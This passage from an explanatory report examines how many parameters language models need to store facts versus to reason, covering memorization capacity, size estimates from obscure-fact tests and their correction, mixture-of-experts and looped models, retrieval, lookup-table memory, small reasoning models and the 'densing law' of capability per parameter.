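where $F$ is the number of facts, $b$ the average number of bits per fact and $c$ the number of bits a parameter stores. Suppose a system must know 1 billion facts, and each answer is one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities. Then $b$ is about 10, and the facts come to 10 billion bits.

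| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for random tokens | 3.6 | 2.8 billion parameters |
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 | 5 billion |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 | 10 billion |
| 1,000 times, then rounding to 4 bits | 0.7 | 14 billion |

The calculation leaves out the names of the things the facts are about and everything the system needs besides facts. But predictable facts take less space. A yes-or-no fact whose answer is "yes" 99% of the time carries only 0.08 bits.

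The same division gives small sizes for other stores of knowledge. Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers, 1 billion bits, would fit in 500 million parameters at 2 bits each. Cyc's 30 million assertions take up about 3 gigabytes as typed. If they compress to a quarter of that, like ordinary source code, 3 billion parameters could hold them. A model with 1 trillion parameters could hold 2,000 times Landauer's estimate. If these estimates are even roughly right, one person's factual knowledge doesn't require a very large model, although the combined knowledge of thousands of specialists might.

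### Why Wikidata seemed to need a trillion parameters

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a much less encouraging estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They estimated that a model would need 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize Wikidata, a public database that they put at about 15 billion facts. Each fact has a subject, an attribute and a value, such as SpaceX, CEO and Elon Musk. They extrapolated the parameter count from their finding that the number of facts a model could learn grew linearly with its size.

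That is about 67 parameters per fact. If each fact takes 10 bits and each parameter stores 1 bit, 15 billion facts would need only 150 billion parameters, almost seven times fewer.

Much of the gap may come from how many bits each fact contains. Lu and colleagues count facts rather than bits, and a value in a real database often takes more bits to specify than one of 1,000 options. If the answer could be any of 100 million names, it would contain up to 27 bits, and the estimate would rise to 400 billion parameters.

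Their standard is also stricter. A fact counts only if the model produces the whole value exactly, and a model's capacity is the size of the largest set of facts on which it is at least 95% accurate. A model that has narrowed an answer to two possibilities gets no credit, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li would count nearly all the bits.

Capacity also depends on the length of training. In tests on a large table of company records, Lu and colleagues found that capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes over the data. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) points out that longer training might therefore have given a better result for Wikidata. With fewer than 35 passes, the models could hardly memorize any facts accurately.

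Real databases also contain facts that follow from one another, such as who runs a company and which company that person runs. In the experiments, learning both directions used about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. The models did save space on closely related details of one company, such as its type and the code for that type.

The trillion-parameter figure is also an extrapolation. The largest model in the company tests had 308 million parameters outside its token table, less than a three-thousandth of the estimate, and nobody has checked that the linear trend holds at that scale.

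The two results are compatible because they measure different things under different conditions. Lu and colleagues concluded that memorizing all public facts was almost implausible in ordinary training, and recommended letting models look facts up instead. Model size is no longer the main obstacle, because several downloadable models now have more than a trillion parameters. But showing a model 15 billion facts 100 times, at 20 tokens per fact, would take 30 trillion tokens, nearly as much text as DeepSeek used to train its V4 models.

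### Estimating size from obscure facts

In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, published Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a test that uses this reasoning in reverse and is meant to reveal a model's size from its score. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. In the easiest tier, a model has to name the capital of Norway. In the fifth, it has to say when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and in the seventh, which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. Other questions are about the work of little-known computer scientists.

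Six existing models set the boundaries between the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier. A model's score $A$ is the average of its scores on the seven tiers.

In a later revision, Bojie Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The best-fitting line was

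$$A = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Ten times as many parameters add about 16 percentage points. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (an $R^2$ of 0.91).

Solving the formula for $N$ gives an estimate of a model's size from its score. GLM-5.2, which was not among the 93 models, scored 72.2%, which corresponds to about 1 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis counted about 753 billion in the model's published file, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4. This error is typical. When Bojie Li predicted the size of each of the 93 models from the other 92, the median error was a factor of 1.48. But 14% of the predictions were wrong by more than a factor of 3, and the formula estimated about 490 billion parameters for a model that has 70 billion.

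For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better than active ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with the biography experiment, in which idle experts stored facts too. The gap may look larger than it is because most of the active counts fall within a narrow range, which lowers their $R^2$, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) note in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. In the first version of the test, size predictions based on active parameters were only about 13% less accurate.

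### Estimates for closed models and a correction

The first version of the test attracted attention because it put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis and found two serious problems.

The first version subtracted a point for every wrong answer, so a model's score on a hard tier could be negative. According to the published text, these scores stayed negative, but the code changed them to zero. This raised small models' scores most, since they guess more often on questions they can't answer. Raising those scores flattens the line relating score to model size, so a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

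The other problem was in the questions. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers or places had the same name. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They presented this figure as evidence that the method was unreliable, not as the model's true size.

Bojie Li accepted the criticism and replied that he had produced the paper in about four days with AI agents and without any review, and that the test "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under different reasonable choices of scoring and comparison models. His revision drops 89 faulty questions and no longer penalizes wrong answers, so no score can be negative.

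| Model | First version | Corrected by critics | Revised version (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion (0.6–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion (0.2–2.4) |

Even the revised ranges may be too narrow at the top. Very few of the 93 models have a trillion parameters or more, so estimates of several trillion extrapolate the line beyond most of the data. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be a good test of whether the line holds there. The revision came too early to include GPT-6 Astra.

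Some models score low because they often decline to answer, and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", even if the model could have produced the right answer. The revised version estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has only 236 billion parameters, about a seventh of its estimate for Opus 4.6. Bojie Li attributes the decline mainly to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

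Scores depend on training data too. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall rises both with model size and with how often a topic appears. Bojie Li's results show that the particular fact has to appear often, not just its subject. For the best-known places and institutions in his test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Texts that mention a famous bridge nearly always include its name, but few say when it opened. A model trained on unusually many reference works would therefore look larger than it is.

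The estimates are best read as rough measures of how much a model knows. They make it plausible that several leading closed models of early 2026 had about as many parameters as the largest downloadable models, or a few times more. They can't show which of two similar closed models is larger.

### Facts have not become cheaper to store

The test gives a much firmer result about progress over time. Bojie Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. For models of the same size, scores rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If capability per parameter doubled about every three and a half months, as one proposed law holds, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC found the same lack of improvement in the first version, even after correcting the scoring and allowing for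 differences between companies.

It may still be possible to store facts more efficiently. Developers have little commercial reason to teach models obscure facts, such as when small towns were founded, and the biography experiments suggest that better data preparation could raise how much a model retains. But in nearly three years of new models, smaller ones did not catch up with larger ones on obscure facts. By contrast, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend more on reasoning.

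## Whether reasoning needs as many parameters as knowledge

One explanation for the lack of progress on obscure facts is that facts take up a roughly fixed number of parameters, while reasoning needs far fewer than large models have. Most of a large model's parameters would then store facts, and a much smaller model could reason nearly as well if it looked the facts up.

Karpathy calls this smaller model a "cognitive core". According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, he described it on June 27, 2025, as a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability and runs all the time on a personal computer. Pixelbrix's *Karpathy in 2026* attributes to him a lower estimate of about one billion parameters, if developers train the core on high-quality data and connect it to an external memory. Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many parameters as this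 lower estimate.

A year earlier, in a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that such a model is hard to build because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A web page that works through a proof also contains names, dates and notation, and a model trained to predict the next token has to learn all of it. Karpathy expected models to get larger before they could get smaller, because developers would need large models to rewrite the training data in a cleaner form.

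Shrinking a model by moving its knowledge to an outside store works only if reasoning needs fewer parameters than knowledge and the store can replace what the model no longer contains. Reasoning here means working out an answer in steps from information already at hand, and knowledge means facts the model has to recall.

### The best model size for facts and for code

If facts need more parameters than reasoning, the best size for a model should depend on what it has to do. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this on models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters, using nine compute budgets. Within each budget, they trained larger models on less text. The smallest budget, for example, is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 400 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens. They measured how well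 each model predicted the correct answers to factual questions and to programming tasks, then fitted a curve to find the best model size for each kind of task. They used programming to represent reasoning, which is hard to define in general.

Roberts and colleagues found that the best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than scaling laws for general text recommend, while the best models for programming were smaller and trained on more text. They saw this pattern on one group of tests, then confirmed it on a second group they had set aside.

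The training text could have caused the difference, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. The researchers therefore varied these shares, raising code to more than 80% in one mixture. The best model size for programming grew with the share of code. But when code and factual text had equal shares, the best size for factual questions was still larger than the best size for programming. The two sizes matched only when the training text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

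Roberts and colleagues suggest that code is easier to compress than facts. Tests covering many programming languages also favored larger models than tests in Python alone did, perhaps because the details of a rare language are facts to memorize.

This supports the direction of Karpathy's claim but doesn't give a size for the core, because finding the best way to use a fixed budget is different from finding the fewest parameters a skill needs. Roberts and colleagues were also able to vary the text only at the smallest budget, and code may not be representative of other kinds of reasoning.

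### What extra experts add

Designers can add parameters to a mixture-of-experts model without adding computation per token. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) used this to test memory and reasoning separately.

In the memory test, models were trained on invented phone books with five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. Each model was scored by the largest book from which it could give more than 90% of the numbers exactly. Mixture-of-experts models did as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters, no matter how few of those parameters were active. One with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many parameters.

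The reasoning task was to find the shortest route between two of 50 points, given a list of the connections between them. The model trained on a million such maps and was then tested on new ones. Adding experts hardly helped on this task, and accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

Jelassi and colleagues also prove a related result for one-layer models, using the simpler question of whether a two-step route exists. Attention gathers information about the connections into a single vector, and the expert receives only that vector. If the vector is too short to carry the information the answer depends on, no expert can recover it, so adding experts does not help. A dense model with somewhat longer vectors can solve the problem. Longer vectors require more active parameters, so some reasoning does seem to need a minimum number of them, which grows with the size of the problem.

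The same split appeared in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Scores on factual questions rose with total parameters, while scores on common sense and mathematics depended more on active ones. The larger mixture-of-experts models also had a bigger gap between their scores on math problems from the training data and their scores on new ones, which suggests that the extra experts were partly memorizing solutions.

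These models were small, and the findings don't imply that a billion active parameters are enough. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion for each token. That may be more than reasoning requires, but the phone-book and route tests don't show how much more.

### Running the same layers again

Designers can also add computation without adding storage. A looped model passes its vectors through the same layers several times. Running four layers six times takes as much computation as running 24 separate layers once, but the four layers have only a sixth as many parameters.

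*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares an ordinary 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters with looped models that had 12, 8, 6 or 4 layers and repeated them enough times to match its computation. The looped models were worse at predicting text and at answering factual questions from memory. On simple tests designed to isolate reasoning, all of them beat the 24-layer model, including the one with only four layers. On math word problems and questions about a supplied text, looping made up for much more of the performance lost by having fewer parameters than it did on factual recall.

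Looping does not let a model store more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) measured how much models with 1 million to 40 million parameters could memorize when they ran through their layers once and when they did so four times. They stored about 2 bits per parameter either way. This is expected because running the same weights again doesn't increase the number of values they can take.

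Some layers are better suited to reuse than others. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested looping in models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Looping a few layers just after the start worked best. With the same training compute, looping more layers gave steadily worse results, and a badly placed loop could perform worse than having no loop.

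Experiments with looped models give the most direct evidence so far that knowledge and reasoning use parameters differently, since running the same layers repeatedly improves reasoning but not knowledge. But looping saves memory rather than computation, so a small core that runs its layers many times may be no faster than a large model.

### Answers with and without working

Yang, Gao and Wu's *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* tested 15 existing models, whereas the experiments above changed how models were built or trained. Each model answered the same multiple-choice questions in two modes. In the fast mode, it had to answer at once. In the slow mode, it gave a quick answer, reasoned step by step and then answered again. The paper treats accuracy in the fast mode as a measure of knowledge and the improvement from fast to slow as a measure of reasoning.

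Reasoning can lower a model's score if it changes too many right answers to wrong ones. On MMLU, the exam also used to test Chinchilla, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got 53.9% right in the fast mode. In the slow mode it corrected 29.9% of its wrong answers, which added 13.8 points, but changed 32.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, which subtracted 17.7 points. Its score fell to 50.0%.

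| Model | Fast accuracy | Slow accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 35.1% | 35.1% | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1% | 82.4% | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 50.0% | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 81.1% | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7% | 85.6% | 54.6% | 5.5% |

From the smallest Qwen model to the 32-billion-parameter one, fast accuracy rose by 25.6 points, while the benefit of reasoning rose by 5.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that size helps knowledge more than reasoning. The paper's closing summary states the reverse, but its numbers support the abstract, which matches this conclusion. Most of the increase in the benefit of reasoning came by about 8 billion parameters, largely because models of that size changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

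Part of this result comes from how they measure reasoning. A model that already gets 80% of questions right has few mistakes left to correct, and those are probably on the hardest questions. The share of wrong answers that reasoning corrects accounts for the smaller number of mistakes but not for their difficulty, and it barely changed with model size. Fast answers may also involve some silent reasoning, so their accuracy doesn't measure only knowledge.

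QwQ has 32 billion parameters, the same as the largest Qwen model in the table, but its developers trained it specifically to reason. It corrected 55% of its wrong answers, while the Qwen model corrected 34%. Making Qwen 21 times larger, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, raised the share corrected by only four percentage points. Over this range, training seems to matter much more than size for correcting mistakes.

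Reasoning helped little when the model lacked a fact. Across the 15 models, it raised scores by an average of 19 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered them by 1.4 points in history and 3 in political science.

Yang and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity in the two modes and found that the early layers behaved much the same while the later ones differed. They infer that recall happens mainly in the early layers and reasoning in the later ones. That may be right, but this evidence is weaker than the scores, because a difference in the model's output has to appear in the layers nearest the output, wherever the facts are stored.

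### Small models with large-model scores

The strongest case for a small core comes from models trained almost entirely for reasoning. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that the Chinese company Sina Weibo developed for under $8,000. The company reports that the model beat DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on AIME25, a set of competition math problems.

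Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *VibeThinker-3B*. They started from an existing 3-billion-parameter model for code and trained it on many worked solutions to problems in math, programming and science. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with extra weight on problems that the model solved about half the time. Next, they trained a single model on the best solutions from each stage, and finally they trained it to follow instructions.

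| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Kimi K2.5 (1T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 (competition math) | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad math) | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| OJBench (harder programming) | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 54.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 |

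VibeThinker-3B matches models more than 200 times its size on AIME26 but trails them by 12 to 17 points on GPQA Diamond. Xu and colleagues explain this with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which holds that reasoning on problems with checkable answers compresses into a small set of reusable procedures, while broad knowledge takes more parameters because it has to cover a huge number of separate facts and rare cases.

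The model also attempted 32 problems from LeetCode programming contests, four times each, and passed 123 of the 128 attempts, or 96.1%. GPT-5.2 passed 95.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 86.7%, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of them. The contests were held between late April and the end of May 2026, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the solutions.

These are a company's results for its own model, and most of the other models' scores come from their developers or from public rankings. Developers have also released stronger models since. More importantly, a contest problem states everything the solver needs and has an answer that a program can check, which is true of few jobs. Xu and colleagues say that the model has not matched leading general-purpose systems in broad ability.

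Size does not account for the whole gap on science questions either. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B and scores 6 points higher on GPQA Diamond, though it does much worse at math. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scores 81.9, nearly matching DeepSeek V3.2. The test requires both reasoning and knowledge, and a model's training evidently affects both.

When VibeThinker-3B made 32 attempts at each problem and checked the main claims in each attempt, its AIME26 score rose to 97.1, but its GPQA Diamond score rose only to 72.9. This fits the history and politics results, where extra reasoning couldn't supply a missing fact.

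The small model also depends on large ones, because it learned from worked solutions that stronger "teacher" models wrote. This is a form of distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), and it is close to what Karpathy predicted in 2024. A 3-billion-parameter model can evidently hold these skills, but it's less clear that anyone could have produced it without first building a much larger one.

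### Looking facts up in text

A core that stores few facts needs a way to look them up. The usual method is retrieval, in which a program finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input. For example, if a user asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, the program might find an article about the town and add it to the input.

Beforehand, a program has split a collection of documents into passages. A separate small network has turned each passage into a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector $q$, and the program scores each passage vector $p$ by

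$$\text{score} = \frac{q\cdot p}{|q|\,|p|}.$$

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$, a passage on the town's history at $(0.6, 0.8)$ scores 0.96, and a passage on the poet T. S. Eliot at $(0, 1)$ scores 0.6. The program puts the few highest-scoring passages before the question. The model then only has to find the date in the text and copy it.

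With a search tool, the model decides when to search and what to search for, and it can search again if the results don't help. This is more flexible, since one result may lead to another question, but it depends on the model choosing good searches.

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that looking facts up takes much less computation than storing them in a model's weights. When someone asks which email in their inbox is most important, a dense model uses all its weights, including those that store the order of the kings of England. In the rare case where an email mentions a king, a short summary from a search would be enough.

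A fairly small model seems able to make use of text it is given. In an experiment in *Thinking as Compression* (2026), models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters condensed long texts into notes, and a separate model with 8 billion parameters answered questions from the notes. The answers improved clearly when the note-writing model grew from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, but only slightly above that size.

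### Looking phrases up in a table

DeepSeek has put a different kind of memory, a lookup table, inside the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary network spends several layers recognizing a familiar name. In one published example, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents "Wales" as a country in the first three layers, as a royal title in the next two, and as Diana only in the sixth. A table could supply much of this information in one step.

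Their table is called Engram. When the model reaches "Wales", the lookup works as follows:

1. The program takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales". It ignores differences such as capital letters.
2. It passes each phrase through eight hash functions. A hash function is a short calculation that turns any phrase into a row number, always the same one for the same phrase.
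3. It reads the 16 rows and joins them into one vector. Different phrases may share a row, because there are more phrases than rows, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
4. The model turns this vector into a key $k$ and a value $v$, and compares the key with its current internal vector $h$.
5. It adds $\alpha v$ to its internal vector and continues with the next attention step.

The number $\alpha$ is a gate between 0 and 1,

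$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h\cdot k/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and the model has first rescaled $h$ and $k$ to a standard size. If the text is about a ship called the *Princess of Wales*, the key fits the context badly, the gate stays near 0 and the model mostly ignores the row. Training sets the contents of the rows along with the other weights, so nobody writes the entries by hand. (The full design also combines the results for neighboring tokens.)

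Cheng and colleagues compared two models trained on the same text, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. In the other, they removed 17 of the 72 experts that the router chooses from in each layer and used the freed parameters for a table with 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
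| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| MATH (competition math) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |

Of the results listed here, reasoning improved most and recall of obscure facts hardly improved, although one would expect a lookup table to help most with facts. This is probably because the lookup table's rows store common phrases more than facts about the world. The table helps the model recognize phrases early, which leaves more layers for everything else. Cheng and colleagues found that the internal vectors after layer 5 of the model with the lookup table looked most like those after about layer 12 of the model without it.

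The table can't replace the rest of the network. The model performed best when the table held 20 to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any one token. At about 60%, it did no better than a model without a table, and above that it did worse.

Engram therefore leaves the total number of parameters unchanged, but they no longer all have to be on the GPU. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes the table as needing a lot of storage but little computation, which makes it suitable for cheaper memory. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows before the model needs them. Cheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3% when they kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model now contain Engram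 layers.

### Whether worked examples are part of the skill

Goedecke likes the idea of a cognitive core but doubts that anyone can fully separate reasoning from facts. People learn a technique from particular examples and can apply it generally only after a lot of practice. Someone who has forgotten every proof they read would probably struggle to write a new one. Similarly, if a model's skill still depends on the examples it learned from, removing them would remove the skill too.

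The results on experts are some evidence against this. If stored examples made a model good at math, extra experts should have helped more than they did. Instead, they widened the performance gap between familiar problems and new ones. The looped models also reasoned well with less room for examples. But a small model can still store many examples. VibeThinker-3B was trained on a great many worked solutions, and at 2 bits per parameter it could store up to 6 billion bits, enough for many of those solutions in condensed form.

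Engram doesn't settle the question either, because the phrases in its table remain available to the model at every step. A more direct test would be to leave one family of examples out of the training data and see whether the model could still use the technique on other subjects. For now, the objection seems strong against cutting facts out of a finished model but weaker against training a small model on well-chosen examples.

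### Whether small models can hold broad ideas

Reasoning might also depend on abstractions that need many parameters. Goedecke cites Anthropic research in which a small model asked about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also activated patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning relies on such ideas, a small core may always reason poorly on problems unlike those in its training.

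The proof about two-step routes gives this some support, since it shows that a model's vectors can be too short for a problem however much else the model stores. VibeThinker-3B's scores also support it. The model matches much larger models on AIME26 but scores 10 to 16 points lower than they do on the harder programming test. Xu and colleagues attribute its weaknesses mainly to a lack of knowledge, but contest programming needs few outside facts, so some of this gap is probably in reasoning. However, the looped models show that a network can make up for some missing parameters by computing for longer.

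Even a good small core might not be very useful if large models remain better. GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, and Goedecke notes that a later Gemma model 58 times smaller gets about 65%. People once expected a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a phone to change everything. Small models have since passed that level, but he thinks they remain mostly toys because people can use something much better over the internet. His argument is about demand and doesn't show that general competence requires a large model.

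### Knowing what to look up

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a model has to know something before it can tell what it is missing. Suppose a user asks for a breakfast menu for someone who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Grapefruit juice can raise the drug to dangerous levels in the blood. A model that has never learned this may well suggest grapefruit without searching first, because nothing in the question suggests that it lacks information.

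The small models' successes provide little evidence about this problem, because contest problems contain all the information a solver needs and the note-taking experiment supplied the text. The training that Xu and colleagues describe doesn't include practice with search tools either. The results for history and politics are more relevant because they show models reasoning at length without the facts they needed, and sometimes abandoning a right answer as a result.

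Automatic lookup avoids part of the difficulty. A retrieval program searches on every question, even when the model hasn't detected a gap in its knowledge, and a passage on simvastatin and food would probably score well here. Engram also looks up every phrase automatically. But a retrieval program finds only passages that resemble the question. If the user asks why an old man's legs hurt and mentions his pills only in passing, the user or the model has to connect the pills to the pain before searching for a link.

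A core therefore needs a broad outline of many subjects but can leave the details outside. The outline may not take much room. By Landauer's estimate, everything an adult remembers would fill only about half of a billion-parameter model, although the core's reasoning skills would have to share that space. People manage to look things up with that much in memory, but each person mostly does so in fields they know. A core that had to notice what a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer each would needs an outline of all their fields, which might not fit in a billion parameters.

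## Where size is a poor guide to capability

In August 2026 a language model with 27 billion parameters scored 52 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it was only one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Other differences between models can therefore almost make up for a 60-fold difference in size. This is consistent with the scaling laws, which hold only for models trained in the same way.

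### More capability from each parameter

A group at Tsinghua University proposed a measure of this in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They take a series of reference models, all trained with one recipe, and work out how the score rises with size. For a new model $M$ with score $S_M$, they find the size at which a reference model would get the same score and divide it by the new model's actual size:

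$$\rho(M) = \frac{N_{\text{ref}}(S_M)}{N_M}.$$

A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number the model has. If a model with 3 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 4.

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports a trend fitted to 29 downloadable base models (models without the extra training that turns them into assistants). The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, density rises about twelvefold in a year, so a score that takes 100 billion parameters today would take about 8 billion a year from now.

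*Densing Law of LLMs* explains the trend through the scaling-law formula, in which better data, algorithms and network designs can raise the exponent $\alpha$. A small increase in $\alpha$ can have the same effect as more than doubling the number of parameters. With Epoch's constants, a model with 10 billion parameters has a parameter term of 0.160. If a better recipe raised $\alpha$ from 0.348 to 0.36 and changed nothing else, the term would fall to 0.121. Reaching that value under the old recipe would take about 22 billion parameters.

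Developers sometimes improve a model without changing its size, which shows the effect of training more directly. DeepSeek released new weights for V4 Flash at the end of July 2026 but kept the model at 284 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both versions on realistic work tasks, and the Elo rating rose from 1189 to 1559. On an ordinary Elo scale, the new version would win about 89% of comparisons with the old one.

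Something similar happened to its successor, V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released on September 9 and updated with new weights on October 17. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, reports DeepSeek's own figures, which show the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, rising from 31.2 to 42.3. The new version also wrote shorter outputs, so it probably didn't improve by computing for longer.

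### Doubts about density

Density depends on how well the tests measure ability. The Tsinghua group acknowledges that nobody can measure a model's absolute capability, so it measures density only relative to its reference models, using popular benchmarks. Developers watch the same benchmarks, and if they add text that resembles the questions to their training data, the score and the density both rise, even if the model is no better at other work.

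The measure also does not account for where a small model's ability came from. It divides by the small model's parameters alone, even if that model learned from text that a larger one wrote.

Capability per parameter has risen only for some abilities. The number of obscure facts a model knows still rises with its size, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) attributes the gains on reasoning tests to better use of the parameters that handle procedures and language.

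The trend can't last indefinitely, though the Tsinghua group expects it to continue for a considerable period. At 3.3 months per doubling, the abilities of today's 27-billion-parameter models would fit into a million parameters in about four years. At 2 bits per parameter, a million parameters can store roughly 250 kilobytes of facts, less than the text of a long novel. The doubling time summarizes how fast developers improved their models over a few years, and the paper doesn't explain why that rate should stay constant.

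### Equal scores at unequal sizes

Comparing models from one date removes some of the effect of progress. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, an American company, released a model called Inkling and, two weeks later, a smaller one called Inkling Small. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gives the results:

| | Inkling Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 276 billion | 975 billion |
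| Active parameters | 12 billion | 41 billion |
| Intelligence Index | 40 | 41 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 89% | 87% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49% | 46% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 15% | 24% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy) | 31% | 40% |

The two models are nearly equal on average, but the smaller one is slightly better at science and programming and much worse at recalling facts. The gap in recall may barely affect an index's total, depending on the index's weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version (5.0.1, newer than the one used in July) in which factual accuracy counts for 10% of the total. A nine-point gap in accuracy would therefore change the total by less than one point.

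As of July 30, no downloadable model of Inkling Small's size or smaller had scored above 40. Eighteen days later, Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52 with a tenth of Inkling Small's parameters.

One point on the index is also a very small difference. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in July and 53 in mid-August with the same weights. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to better grading models and reported that scores rose slightly as a result. This change may have raised GLM-5.2's score by more than the gap between it and Qwen3.8 27B.

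By November Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests with harder ones, and Qwen3.8 27B's score had dropped from 52 to 20. Scores from different major versions can't be compared. Size seems to matter more on the harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives a median score of 11 for downloadable models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, and Artificial Analysis' *Inkling* gives a median of 23 for those above 150 billion. Qwen3.8 27B is an exceptional small model that comes close to a typical large one, but Inkling scores 12, barely more than the typical small model.

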